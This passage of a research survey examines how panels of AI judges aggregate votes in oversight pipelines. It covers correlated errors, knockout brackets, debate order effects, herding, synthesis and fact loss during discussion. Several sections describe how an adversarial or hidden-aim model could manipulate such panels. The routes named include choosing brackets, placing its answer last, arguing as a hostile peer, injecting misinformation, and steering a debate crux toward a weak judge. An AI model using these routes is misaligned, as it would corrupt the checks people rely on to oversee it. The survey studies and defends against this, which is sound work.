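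Random seedings also reveal little about what a hostile agenda setter could do. Suppose the only correct candidate beats six of its seven rivals, and the rival that beats it loses to everyone else. The correct candidate wins unless the two meet in the first round, which happens in 45 of the 315 brackets. A random seeding therefore eliminates it one time in seven, and five random seedings would miss all 45 harmful brackets 46% of the time. A setter who could predict who would win each match would choose one of the 45.

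### From consistent judges to consistent panels

Guan and Du measured transitivity separately for each aspect judge. That doesn't show whether the panel is transitive, since transitive judges can still produce a majority cycle. A panel can also be more consistent than its members if their errors are random and cancel out.

Which effect dominates probably depends on why the judges disagree. Qian and colleagues conclude, from indirect evidence, that individual inconsistencies tend to average out in a jury of models. For many single judges, rankings based on exact probabilities did worse than rankings based on simple wins. For the whole jury, they did better on most measures, as one would expect if pooling reduced noise. Xu and colleagues found no cycles when they averaged over all instructions, which also suggests that inconsistencies average out. In both studies the votes are mostly noisy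 answers to the same question, whereas aspect judges answer different questions.

The closest measurements of conflicting criteria use metrics as the voters, rather than judge models. In the HELM results, Gordienko and colleagues found at least one majority cycle in 51 of 57 subjects. That count is generous because a subject qualified if any three metrics produced a cycle among any three models. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) used several metrics as voters on four models and found no cycles, but one model was clearly the best, which left less room for a cycle.

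Cycles would cause the most trouble in a pipeline that keeps revising an answer. *TAME* (2026) points out that if three versions form a majority cycle across scoring categories, a pipeline that accepts any revision that wins most categories can cycle through them forever, even when they all have the same average score. Requiring a single overall score to rise at each step prevents this, but the designer then has to decide how much each category counts.

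### Good correlations and poor selections

A judge can also look reliable in a standard test and still be bad at picking one answer from several. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, which many teams would accept. Landesberg then calculated how much of the possible gain the judge captured:

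recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice),

where each term is the average reference score of the selected answers. Recovery was only 21%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

The correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge whose scores reflect this will agree with the reference scores overall. But best-of-n only requires telling apart answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so 67% of pairs tied and the pipeline often picked at random.

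Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Some pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the overall figures, but both methods were tested on the same pairs. The judge therefore had much of the information that was missing from its scores.

Pairwise judging didn't help in a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a full round-robin. Recovery was 26% with scores and 12% with comparisons for GPT-4.1 mini, and 80% and 69% for GPT-5. The round-robins also used more than twice as many tokens as scoring. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, so the percentages are rough. Still, the results are a reason to test the exact selection procedure a pipeline will use, since a judge that does well on isolated pairs may do worse when its comparisons must pick one winner from four.

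### A test with all 315 brackets

A better test of bracket effects would use problems on which exactly one of eight candidates is acceptable. The panel would vote on all 28 pairs, which would determine the winner of every possible bracket. With five judges and both orders, this would take 280 judge calls per problem, four times as many as a single knockout.

For each problem, the researchers could report how many candidates can win, the share of brackets in which the acceptable one wins, and how many triples are cyclic under the panel's majority vote. Repeating the votes would distinguish stable cycles from random variation in the votes. Guan and Du already collected all 28 comparisons for 300 legal-move problems, so they could calculate much of this for the problems with a single correct candidate.

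To measure the risk from an agenda setter, the researchers could show another model the eight candidates but not the votes, and ask it to choose a bracket that makes a particular wrong candidate win. They would then compare its success rate with that of random brackets. If the acceptable candidate won all 315 brackets on nearly every problem, controlling the bracket would give an adversarial model almost no advantage on such tasks. If the acceptable candidate won only some brackets, the comparison would show how well a model can exploit that control when it has to predict the votes.

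## Experiments: what panels of model judges lose by voting

A panel of models can reach a wrong verdict because its members all make the same mistake, or because the vote overrules a member who was right. A better voting rule might recover the overruled judge's answer, but it can't supply an answer that no judge gave. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so designers need more detailed data to tell how much they could gain by changing the rule.

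### How many votes a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested nine model judges from seven families on a standard language task, deciding whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs has labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always err on the same items. The average, φ, was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective number of judges. For k judges,

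n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

An average over these nine judges varies about as much as an average over 2.2 independent ones. As the number of judges k grows, the number of effective votes n approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding more judges of this kind would never bring the panel to three effective votes. Five of the judges are worth 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four add only 0.22.

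To measure how much accuracy this loses, Kohli simulated a panel whose members err independently. He grouped the items by how much the 100 people disagreed, recorded how often each judge gave each label in each group, and drew every judge's vote separately from those frequencies. The simulation shows the benefit a designer would expect from Condorcet's jury theorem.

| Task | Simulated independent panel | Real panel | Best single judge |
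|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| A second set of sentence pairs | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Shared errors also weaken unanimity as a safeguard. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the first 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. A pipeline that sent items to a person only when the panel split would have sent 681 items for review and still missed those 29 errors.

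Some items are hard, which makes even unrelated judges err together. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.06, at which nine judges would count as about six independent votes. Difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, therefore explains only a small part of the correlation. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, but on 22 of those no label had the support of half the people, so it may be too strong to call the judges wrong there.

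Using models from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was 0.39 across families and 0.44 within them. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the overall average correlation to 0.46.

### Two panels with the same average correlation

A designer can't tell from the effective number of votes whether another rule would help. In two hypothetical panels of nine, every judge is right 70% of the time. In panel A, five judges are copies of one model and the other four are independent. In panel B, all nine judges give the same answer in 28% of cases, as if copying a single judge, and answer independently in the rest. The average error correlation is 0.28 in both, so each panel has about 2.8 effective votes.

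In panel A, the copies always form a majority, so the panel is right 70% of the time. Counting the copies as one judge leaves five independent votes and raises accuracy to 83.7%. Panel B is right 84.5% of the time under majority voting. If both verdicts are equally likely to be correct, and judges err equally often in either direction, no other way of counting panel B's votes would be more accurate.

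Real panels differ in this way too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the best voting method depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or concentrated in a smaller group. Their ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. They suggest using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared errors and choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

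### Panels that take a side when the evidence conflicts

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave judges a claim and a set of evidence and offered four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough evidence. Xu uses "cherry-pick override" to mean declaring a claim supported or refuted when the benchmark labels its evidence as conflicting. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. A panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

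The panel took a side on 28 of 150 conflicting claims, even though the prompt included an instruction not to and three worked examples. Xu had complete votes for 27 of the 28. All three judges chose the same side in 14 of these, and in the other 13, two judges outvoted one that declined to take a side.

Xu also tried a rule under which the panel takes a side only if no judge votes "conflicting". Overrides fell from 28 to 15, and the share of conflicting claims that the panel recognised rose from 77% to 89%. But accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 67%, because a single mistaken judge could now block a correct verdict.

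The value of that trade depends on how common conflicts are, and Xu's sample deliberately contains many. The benchmark's development set has 38 conflicting claims and 427 one-sided ones. At the same rates, the blocking rule would correctly label about five more of the conflicting claims and mislabel about 47 more of the one-sided ones. This might still be acceptable in an oversight pipeline if a "conflicting" label only meant that a person reviews the claim.

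The list of verdicts made a bigger difference than the voting rule. Without the "conflicting" option, a panel took a side on 89% of the conflicting claims, compared with 19% when the option was available. Much of that difference follows from removing the right answer, but it shows how much power an agenda setter has by writing the list.

Asking a different question can also recover information that the original votes don't contain. Xu asked two newer judges, in a fresh prompt, whether the evidence contained both support and refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. All of these figures depend on the benchmark's "conflicting" labels. Xu set out to have people re-check those labels but did not finish.

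### Voting on faulty steps

Majority voting did much worse when judges had to find errors instead of choosing a verdict. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, asked models to list the faulty steps in 200 solutions to advanced mathematics problems, in which people had already marked about 780 faulty steps. They compared three ways of combining the lists:

- Union: flag a step if any juror listed it.
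- Majority: flag a step if more than half the jurors listed it.
- Deliberation: a moderator model picks who speaks, asks jurors to defend or concede their claims, and writes up the agreed faults. The moderator never sees the problem or the solution.

Each cell below gives recall (the share of faulty steps that the jury flagged), then precision (the share of flagged steps that were faulty).

| Jury | Majority | Union | Deliberation |
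|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading models | 63% / 86% | 88% / 72% | 87% / 78% |
| The same jury without GPT-5.4 | 56% / 88% | 83% / 76% | 78% / 79% |
| Five large open-weight models | 43% / 89% | 75% / 77% | 75% / 80% |
| Five smaller open-weight models | 38% / 93% | 79% / 74% | 77% / 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b, run three times | 52% / 87% | 74% / 81% | 79% / 81% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, run three times | 38% / 89% | 63% / 79% | 60% / 83% |

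The smaller open-weight models each caught only 35% to 50% of the faulty steps, so three of the five seldom caught the same one. A majority flagged 38% of the faulty steps. It would have flagged even fewer, about 33%, if the jurors had caught faults independently at the same rates, so shared blind spots don't explain the majority's poor recall. They did reduce the recall of the union, which was 79% and would have been about 93% with independent jurors.

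Deliberation beat majority voting by 9 to 26 points on balanced F1, which combines recall with the share of sound steps that the jury leaves alone. Compared with the union, deliberation scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher on four juries and up to one point lower on the other two, but each jury's score is uncertain by about three points. The jurors also reread the solution while deliberating, which may account for some of the gain. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy gain comes from pooling the independent lists, while deliberation mainly sorts them and removes duplicates.

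They also tested a synthesis stage, in which one model read the solution and all the lists and wrote a new list. Changing that model moved the score by up to 6.4 points, compared with up to 3.7 for changing the moderator.

These gains didn't require different models. Three runs of gpt-oss-120b scored between 67 and 69 individually and 82.3 after deliberation, within the range of the mixed juries. Random variation between runs was enough for each to find faults that the others missed.

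### Median or mean

*DLawBench* compared the median and mean of judges' scores 168,383 times, showing how much the aggregation rule alone can change a score. On a scale from 0 to 1, switching from the median to the mean moved a score by 0.035 to 0.066 on average, depending on the measure. The largest change was 0.333, which happens when two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, making the median 1 and the mean 0.67.

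These changes are large compared with some leaderboard gaps. For example, GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by only 0.016 on legal reasoning. But leaderboard scores average over many consultations, where changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so the comparison doesn't show that any model's rank would change.

Because the judges don't score their own companies' models, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google get the mean of two scores, while all the others get the median of three. The top five models in legal reasoning all come from the judges' companies, so comparing fifth place with sixth means comparing scores calculated by different rules.

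The panel's verdicts matched the majority of three legal experts on 95.5% of 422 checklist items, which supports the panel in general. But this check didn't test whether the median or the mean comes closer to the experts' overall scores.

### Weighting votes by how judges err together

If some judges repeat one another's mistakes, a rule could count their agreement for less. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a statistical model first developed for magnets. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. The evidence for "yes", measured in log-odds, is then

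b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ,

and the rule answers "yes" if the total is at least zero. Here b₀ sets the starting point, aⱼ is the weight of judge j's vote, and bⱼₖ is an adjustment for judges j and k both voting yes. If two judges tend to share false approvals, bⱼₖ is negative, so their joint approval counts for less than the sum of their separate approvals. If the judges depend on one another in the same way whichever answer is correct, the pair terms cancel and an ordinary weighted vote remains.

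The method doesn't need correct answers. It starts with guesses, estimates the weights that fit them, uses those weights to revise the guesses, and repeats. With six judges, it was more accurate than a majority on all three tasks:

| Task | Majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same dependence for both answers | Dependence varies with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
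| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that a rule that assumes judges vote independently can keep making errors however many judges join. Suppose that when the correct answer is "no", about 60% of a large panel votes "no". When it is "yes", about 90% of the judges vote the same way, usually "yes" but sometimes "no". A 90% vote for "no" then means that the correct answer is "yes", because only about 60% vote "no" when "no" is correct. A rule that assumes independence gets all these cases wrong, while one that accounts for the pattern makes almost no errors with a large panel.

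A rule like that is risky with an adversarial judge, which could sometimes bring about a verdict by voting against it. Extra "no" votes can turn the verdict into "yes", which violates the monotonicity condition in Dietrich and List's theorem on strategy-proofness.

The method also needs plenty of data. The fullest version has 42 weights and pair terms to estimate with six judges, and 90 with nine. The results in the table used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. The table doesn't include the best single judge, which is often harder to beat than a majority vote.

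Kohli's results for weighting were much weaker. Weights based on each judge's accuracy raised the panel's score by 0.2 points on the first set of sentence pairs and did not raise it on the other three tasks. Weights based on error correlations raised the score by 0.4 to 1.4 points on three tasks but lowered it by 2.5 on the fourth. That method was unstable, and the best of the other weightings recovered only 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges, not in the rule for combining their votes.

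That conclusion is too strong, because giving one judge all the weight is also a rule, and on the second set of sentence pairs it would have closed 46% of the gap. But it is hard to know which judge to pick. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on that set but only third on the first, so a designer would need trusted examples for each kind of task.

### Diverse juries that gained nothing

In other experiments, no rule for combining votes could have recovered much accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct. The best jury of three scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge, and needed three times as many model runs. All ten possible three-judge juries from the top five judges scored between 88.8% and 89.6%, because those judges shared most of their mistakes.

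Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary judge models with two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On graded criteria, the judge models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors and 87% of the Decider's. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. No jury that took the median of its judges' verdicts was significantly more accurate than its best member.

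Some of these errors may come from missing instructions. Jev and the judge models gave lower ratings than people did on most of the graded tasks, and Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. A clearer rubric might fix that, but another voting rule wouldn't, including the geometric median from RoPoLL, which protects a panel only when fewer than half of its judges are wrong in the same way.

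### How much a better rule could recover

Three of the experiments give enough detail to separate errors on which some judge was right from errors on which none was:

| Experiment | Majority's errors | At least one judge was right | No judge was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a side on conflicting evidence | 27 claims | 13 | 14 |
| Missing faulty steps, smaller open-weight jury | 62% of faulty steps | 40% | 22% |
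| First set of sentence pairs | 28% of items | 23% | 5% |

No voting rule can correct the errors in the last column. The column before it gives only an upper limit on what a better rule could gain, because the rule would still have to pick out the judge who is right. When nine judges choose from three labels, one will often be right by chance. That may be why new weights barely helped on the sentence pairs, where the limit is highest.

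When one of the smaller models flagged a step as faulty, it was right 73% to 92% of the time, but models often missed faulty steps. A single flag should therefore count for more than several failures to flag, yet majority voting weights them equally. Most of the loss on this task comes from the voting rule, and taking the union of the flags recovers it but raises more false alarms. Fact-checking falls in between, because the blocking rule upheld all 13 correct judges who had been outvoted but also let mistaken dissenters overrule the majority.

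### Linked premises remain untested

No panel in these experiments votes on linked premises and a conclusion, so the results don't show how often the contradictions in List and Pettit's theorem arise among model judges. *DLawBench* comes close, because it counts a fact as resolved only if the legal memo both covers it and treats it correctly. But each judge applies both requirements on its own, and the panel then combines the scores. The judges also rate correctness only for facts they think the memo covers, so the panel never has the full set of votes that a premise-based rule needs.

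Xu tested a rule that derives the verdict from separate parts of a claim. It was right on 39% of the one-sided claims, compared with 78% for the panel's direct vote, partly because it had no way to identify the most important parts. However, a single model judged all the parts, so there were no majorities that could contradict one another. The strong correlations between judges suggest that such contradictions would be rarer than among independent judges, but don't show how often they would occur.

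## Experiments: order and conformity in debate and synthesis

Members of most panels in the previous experiments voted without reading one another's answers. In debate and synthesis, models read one another's work first, which can change their answers. List's model of path dependence holds every judge's views fixed, so it leaves this effect out. Reading other answers may help a model find its own mistake, but the model may also abandon a correct answer because the others disagree.

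### Merging answers over several rounds

Recursive self-aggregation, the repeated merging that Venkatraman and colleagues proposed, uses a single model to write and merge all the answers:

1. The model writes N answers to the question.
2. A program draws N random sets of K answers from this pool.
3. The model reads each set and writes one improved answer, which gives a new pool of N.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, then picks an answer from the last pool at random.

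With pools of 16, sets of four and ten rounds, the method raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, from 37.8% to 59.3%. Venkatraman and colleagues also compared it with other methods, using the small model Qwen3-4B. Here the majority vote and the ten-round method each had a budget of 160 answers:

| Task | One answer | Majority vote | One round of merging | Ten rounds |
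|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9% | 68.3% | 56.5% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.6% |
| Programming | 49.6% | – | 51.9% | 56.7% |
| Puzzle games | 53.9% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| Graduate-level multiple choice | 41.9% | 48.2% | 45.9% | 47.4% |

Voting was slightly better on multiple choice, where matching answers are easy to count. It has no entry for programming because two correct programs are rarely identical.

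Merging also makes the pool more uniform. On the programming tasks, a randomly chosen program became more likely to be correct over the rounds, but merging eliminated every correct program on some problems, so the share of problems with at least one correct program in the pool fell by 6% to 8%.

### How an unwanted response spreads

A rough calculation shows how a rare feature can spread through a pool of answers. With sets of four, each answer appears in four of the next round's sets on average. If only one of the four answers in a set has the feature, and the model copies it with probability q, one copy becomes 4q copies on average. The feature spreads if q is above one quarter, whether it is a correct step or a mistake.

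In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) found a mistake that spread this way when they ran recursive self-aggregation with gpt-oss-20b on 131 programming problems. Increasing the pool from 8 to 128 answers took about 16 times as much computation and lowered final accuracy by 6 percentage points.

They then looked closely at one problem. The instructions asked for a complete Python program, but 5.8% of the first 128 answers contained calls to an outside tool, which the test software didn't support. By the tenth round, 40% of the answers in the pool did. With sets of four, a copying rate of about 31% would be enough to produce that rise. The calls stayed rare in pools of eight, perhaps partly by chance, since at a starting rate of 5.8%, about 62% of such pools would start with no tool call to copy.

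Buvanesh and colleagues limited the spread by having the model score the answers between rounds. Their method, SCORPIO, shuffles the pool into groups of four, has the model score each group together, and averages the scores over several shuffles. Only the higher-scoring half goes into the next round of merging. On the one test problem with the tool calls, this reduced the calls to almost zero and raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. With scoring, larger pools also improved accuracy on the full set, reversing the overall pattern.

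Scoring helps only if the model can recognise good answers, and averaging repeated scores doesn't correct every error. If the model scores a particular wrong answer above a particular right one 40% of the time, averaging many scores will tend to remove the mistake, but at 60% it will tend to make the mistake permanent. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that, as computation grows, consistent mistakes of this kind account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. In a recursive pipeline, an answer that the scorer consistently overrates would have an advantage in every round.

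### Training a model to overrule the majority

A synthesis model can also learn when to side with a minority. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model, AggLM, to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem and write a final one, and rewarded it for correct answers. The training data included every set of eight in which the most common answer was wrong, plus half as many sets in which it was right.

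On AIME 2025, AggLM scored 50.0%, compared with 45.9% for a majority vote and 35.7% for a single solution. At least one of the eight solutions was correct 61.4% of the time, so AggLM achieved 56% of the possible gain over a single solution and the vote achieved 40%. AggLM's advantage over the vote was largest when the most common answer had few votes. When most solutions agreed, it did about as well as the vote.

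Accuracy depended partly on the mix of training data. The same model scored 44.9% without training, 46.1% after training only on sets of solutions whose majority answer was wrong, and 46.7% after training on all the sets. AggLM also beat voting on solutions from a larger model, although each of the four test sets had only 30 problems.

Ordinary training can make a model worse at merging. When Venkatraman and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to solve problems directly, its results with recursive self-aggregation fell on four of five tasks. When they included merging in the training, the model did significantly better than the untrained version on four of the five.

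Both teams trained their models on problems with known answers. An oversight pipeline would need the same skill on outputs that are hard to check, where a model that overrules the majority may be correcting an error or introducing one.

### The last answer has the most influence

In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied a form of multi-agent debate in which each model first answers alone, then reads the others' answers in a single prompt and answers again. Using ten copies of a model and one round of debate, they changed only the order of the answers. The "fixed" order keeps each agent in its place, and the "random" order shuffles them. "Truth First" puts the agents with correct answers at the start, and "Truth Last" puts them at the end.

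Fixed and random orders gave similar accuracy, while Truth Last was significantly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 22%, though their detailed results include a gain of 24.4 percentage points. The effect varied widely across the nine models. On logical deduction, the gain was 22.8 points for the small Qwen2.5 3B, 3.2 for GPT-4o mini and zero for Qwen-plus.

Truth Last measures how far the order of the agents can change the result. It isn't usable as a method, because the researchers need the correct answers to arrange the agents. In a further test on a few questions, they combined up to 40 agents with correct answers and 40 with incorrect ones. The outcome tended to favour the view that came later, whether or not it was correct.

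For cases where the truth is unknown, Zhang and colleagues propose Multi-Agent Debate Consistency, or MADC. The program counts how many other agents share each agent's answer, then puts the agent with the most agreement last. This improved debate by at most 9.6 points. In the three cases where it helped most, however, a simple vote on independent answers did about as well or better:

| Model and task | Vote without debate | Ordinary debate | Debate with MADC | Truth Last |
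|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometry | 74.0% | 65.2% | 74.8% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, logic | 86.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, logic | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 64.0% |

In these cases, MADC mostly recovered accuracy that the debate had lost. It would also give a wrong majority the most influential position.

An adversarial model that controlled the order of answers would need less information than one that set a knockout bracket, because it could put its preferred answer last without predicting individual matches. A program can prevent this by shuffling the answers separately for each reader.

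### Votes that other models can see

The order of votes can also matter if later voters see the earlier ones. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 work on difficult science questions. Each model could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and any new answer restarted the voting.

When the votes were hidden, the answer that received the first vote won on 54.1% of questions. When the models could see earlier votes and the reasons for them, it won on 67.8%. Even with hidden votes, the first vote should partly predict the winner, because it counts towards the result and a good answer tends to attract votes early, so the 13.7-point increase is the better measure of herding. In their logs, models also explicitly cited an answer's existing majority as a reason to vote for it.

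The models worked at their own speed, so the fastest one voted first. A fast judge could therefore have extra influence even if every judge has one vote. Hiding the votes until all the judges have finished removes this advantage.

Showing which model wrote each answer, instead of keeping the answers anonymous, raised the rate at which GPT-5 voted for its own answer from 81.0% to 88.4%. The share of questions on which its answer won rose from 29.8% to 40.9%, and ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%.

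When votes were hidden and answers were anonymous, the group answered 87.4% of the questions correctly. The best single model scored 85.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. At least one model had the right answer on 95.5% of questions, so wrong majorities still outvoted some correct answers, as they do in panels that vote without discussion.

### Voting compared with consensus

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways for three agents to reach a decision. Under the three consensus rules, the agents revise an answer until more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them agree. Under the four voting rules, they discuss the question for three rounds and then choose among several answers.

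With Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, consensus scored 2.8 percentage points higher than voting on knowledge tests but 13.2 points lower on reasoning tests. The reasoning figure averages three tasks with very different results. Voting led by 0.2 points on multi-step questions, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 26.4 on murder mysteries. On the mysteries, the small model had trouble following the instructions under consensus rules. Voting's large lead there disappeared with the 70B version, which followed them. Without the mysteries, voting's average lead on reasoning with the 8B model was 6.7 points.

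The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule, because consensus groups stopped after an average of 1.4 rounds and voting groups after 3.4. In a separate test, longer discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy.

The decision rule also affected when agents declined to answer. In the reading test, voting was better when the passage contained the answer, but consensus was better when it didn't, especially if agreement had to be unanimous. Approval voting, where each agent can support any number of answers, failed to produce a decision 59% of the time because agents often approved every answer.

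### When debate does worse than a vote

The agents in a debate can also vote before they start talking, which provides a useful comparison. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, took a majority vote among three agents' first answers and another after two rounds of debate. They tested ten groups made up of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B:

| Task | Groups that did worse after debate | Largest fall | Largest gain |
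|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 10 of 10 | 8.0 points | none |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 7 of 10 | 12.0 points | 5.6 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 4 of 10 | 6.8 points | 4.4 points |

Many of the changes were small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but scores on common-sense questions fell consistently. Overall, agents changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed. Wynn and colleagues also instructed agents to maximise a payoff for correct answers, but this didn't significantly reduce the harmful changes.

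These models are small and old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. But the designer of any pipeline can still test whether discussion helps by saving the first answers and comparing the votes before and after debate on questions with known answers.

Kaesberg and colleagues had more success by limiting communication between agents. When every agent wrote a first draft before reading the others', accuracy on multi-step questions rose by an average of 3.3 points. A stricter version, in which agents could see the previous round's answers but couldn't discuss them, raised it by 7.4 points. Telling agents to be more critical made little difference.

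### Facts that disappear during discussion

A group can also lose information before it reaches a verdict. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this with a test called DelibTrace in *The Deliberative Illusion*. They broke the background to a moral dilemma or news story into separate facts and marked those that could change a reader's judgment. They gave each agent some of the facts and a starting position, then checked after each round of discussion which facts still appeared in any agent's response.

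After three rounds, the groups had lost between 22% and 72% of the important facts, depending on the model, the subject and who could read whose responses. GPT-4.1 agents lost the most. On news stories, they lost 67.8% when every agent read all the others' responses, compared with 19.2% when they wrote the same number of responses without interacting. The lost facts tended to be more specific than the ones that remained. The agents also came to agree more while relying on less evidence.

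An agent may stop mentioning a fact because it is no longer in dispute, and some compression is useful. But losing facts may also lead to wrong verdicts. To test this, Wan and colleagues used moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, the group got 19.2% of them wrong. That figure may overstate the harm, because the single model was right on every selected case, so random variation could only make the results worse.

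A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 preserved 59.8% of the important facts in news stories, compared with 35.7% for a mix of three GPT models. Diversity may not be the reason, because the mixed group did only slightly better than the 56% average of groups that each used just one of its models: GPT-4.1 (32%), Gemini 3 (65%) and Qwen 3.5 (72%).

Wan and colleagues also gave one agent false information and instructed it to argue against the others. GPT-4.1 could identify all the false claims when it had the complete news story. In the group discussions, where each honest agent had only part of the story, 58.9% of the final outputs repeated the misinformation. A record of the original facts, kept outside the discussion, would let a later stage check for false additions and missing evidence.

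### One model that reads its peers

In some pipelines, one model reads the others' answers and makes the decision. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave such a model answers and reasons from five peers. They instructed some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. They also randomised the order of the responses, which keeps position effects from favouring either side.

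Most models withstood one or two hostile peers, but accuracy collapsed with three. With five, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A majority vote among the peers would also fail if three agreed on the same wrong answer, so the collapse doesn't by itself show that a synthesis model is worse than a vote.

The clearer disadvantage is that the way peers write can affect a synthesis model, whereas a vote counts each peer once, however long or polished its argument is. When a single hostile peer expanded its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, accuracy fell on most tasks. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 percentage points on some questions about social bias. Hostile peers were also more effective when they ran on stronger models. Appeals to expertise or logic further reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B on academic questions, though the smaller 7B version was largely unaffected.

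### Debate for a weaker judge

In the debates described so far, peers try to answer a question together, and the main problem is that agents give in to the others. When debaters must defend opposing answers before a weaker judge, the greater risk is that the judge believes the more persuasive debater. Results from peer debate therefore don't show whether debate helps a weak judge, though it sometimes did in Elasky and colleagues' tests. Ko and colleagues' experiment is relevant to both settings because their deciding model resembles a judge that reads conflicting arguments.

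In collaborative disagreement resolution, an approach that comes from human mediation, debaters work through their disagreement together instead of defending fixed positions. They identify where they disagree, examine the evidence for the conflicting claims, and either reach agreement or isolate the crux, the specific point that divides them. Non-expert model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this approach, compared with 49.2% with standard debate.

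The gain of 12.9 points is encouraging for models that cooperate, but a model with hidden aims could concede harmless points and steer the discussion towards a crux that a weak judge is likely to misjudge. Debaters already influence the course of the argument in ordinary debate, and here they would also help decide which question remains at the end. A designer could reduce this risk by letting either model send an unresolved objection to the judge even after the other proposes a crux.

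## Observation: courts, committees and AI systems in use

Courts and committees faced these problems long before panels of AI judges existed. Some courts also publish each member's vote on each question, which operators of AI systems rarely do, so court records are a good place to look for the effects outside a laboratory.

### One appeal and three linked questions

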